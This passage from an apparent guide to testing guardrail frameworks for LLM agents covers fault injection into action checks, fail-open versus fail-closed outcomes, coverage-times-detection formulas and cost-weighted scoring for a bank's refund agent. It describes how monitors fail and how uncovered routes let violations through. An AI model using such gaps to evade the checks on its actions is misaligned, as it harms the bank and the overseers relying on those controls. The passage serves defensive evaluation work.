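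The length of a fault matters too. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. A framework that retries might recover from a one-second disconnection but pay the refund unchecked during a long outage, so the tester should try both.

#### What to record

For each run, the tester records what the caller received, what the payment ledger contains and what the framework logged. Any one of these could be misleading without the others. The table shows some possible results for the forbidden £5,000 refund:

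| Caller received | Ledger | Framework's log | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An error | No payment | Check failed | Failed closed, with an accurate log |
| A confirmation | One payment | Check failed | Failed open, with an accurate log |
| A confirmation | One payment | Check passed | Failed open without anyone knowing |
| An error | One payment | Request blocked | Stopped the reply but not the payment |
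| A confirmation | Two payments | One payment | Retried a refund that had already gone through |

Double payments are a realistic risk. When Xu dropped or delayed the response to an action that had already taken effect, simpler configurations repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full configuration never did.

The proxy should log every fault it delivers. Xu's original trials had no record of whether a response had been dropped or delayed, so Xu had to run another set. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) solves this by marking the affected call in the trace, the record of each step in a run.

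The tester should report unknown results as unresolved and leave a cell empty when the test can't be run. For example, a tester can't disconnect a filter that runs inside Microsoft's own service. Counting that cell as a pass would reward products for being hard to test.

The tester should also measure speed without any faults, because handling failures well can slow a framework down. Xu's full configuration ran at about one-seventh the speed of the fail-open version. It also did not complete an action without saved evidence, so when Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved.

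### Combining coverage with detection

Coverage and detection describe different parts of a framework, but a buyer wants to know how many violations it stops. In the simplest case, the tester can multiply them:

$$\text{share of violating actions stopped} = \text{coverage} \times \text{detection rate}$$

Coverage here counts only violating actions, and the detection rate is the check's recall on the ones it covers. With invented figures for two frameworks:

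| | Coverage | Detection rate | Violations stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework A | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Framework B | 90% | 70% | 63% |

B stops more violations although its detector is worse. A benchmark that tested only the detectors would rank A first.

The formula assumes that every check finishes and that the framework acts on the verdict in time. If a share $a$ of checks finish, then:

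$$\text{share stopped} = c\,[\,a r + (1-a)k\,]$$

Here $c$ is coverage, $r$ is the detection rate, and $k$ is 1 if the framework fails closed and 0 if it fails open. If only 90% of B's checks finish, B stops 56.7% of violations when it fails open and 65.7% when it fails closed. The second figure is higher than the original 63% only because B then stops every action whose check doesn't finish, including permitted ones. Neither formula covers a parallel check that finishes after the refund has gone through.

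The tester must also measure the detection rate across all the actions that the framework covers. Suppose B catches 95% of violations in ordinary tool calls but only 39% on its other routes, where it has less information, for a rate of 70% overall. If the tester measured detection on tool calls alone, the formula would give 85.5% instead of 63%.

Counting every violation equally can lead to choosing the wrong framework. Suppose that of 100 violating actions, 50 are payments that cost the bank £1,000 each and 50 are minor file changes that cost £10 each. Framework A covers only the payments and prevents £47,500 of losses. Framework B covers 45 actions of each kind and prevents about £31,800. A is better for this bank even though it stops fewer violations.

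B stops an average of 63% of violations spread across all routes, but it stops none from an attacker who knows the system and uses only the 10% of routes it doesn't cover. The two frameworks' percentages can't be added together, because both may stop the same violations.

### Whether to publish a single score

A bank comparing guardrail frameworks eventually has to choose one, and a single score makes that easier. A long list of results also lets each vendor advertise whichever test it won. If the tester publishes the scoring formula before the test, vendors can't choose their own measure afterwards.

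The difficulty is choosing the weights. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 permitted actions along with the 100 violations. A checks half of them and wrongly blocks 1% of those, or 50 actions. B checks 90% and wrongly blocks 5% of those, or 450. If each wrong block costs the bank £2 and each missed violation costs $h$ pounds, the total costs are:

$$\text{cost}_A = 52.5h + 100 \qquad \text{cost}_B = 37h + 900$$

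A is cheaper if a missed violation costs less than about £52, and B is cheaper above that. Cost is a useful score for a bank that knows $h$, but another company with the same test results could correctly choose the other product.

Giving equal weight to security and task completion doesn't solve the problem. *LEANGUARD* reports tests on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, using a configuration that mostly limited the agents to reading data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A simple average of attacks stopped and tasks completed would still rise from 47.6 to 53.3. The average also hides the results on telecom tasks, which rarely required changing data. On those tasks, direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and agents completed as many as before.

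A framework can also earn a high average score despite a failure that should rule it out. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, uses conformance levels instead of an average. A system must meet all six mandatory requirements to call itself compliant, so high speed can't make up for a missing one. An extended level adds three recommended requirements. But a level doesn't help a buyer choose between two compliant products, and its value depends on who wrote the requirements.

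The bank could combine the two approaches by first rejecting any framework that pays a refund without a valid verdict, then using the cost formula to choose among the rest. If the tester publishes the coverage, detection and false-block figures separately, other buyers can repeat the calculation with their own costs.
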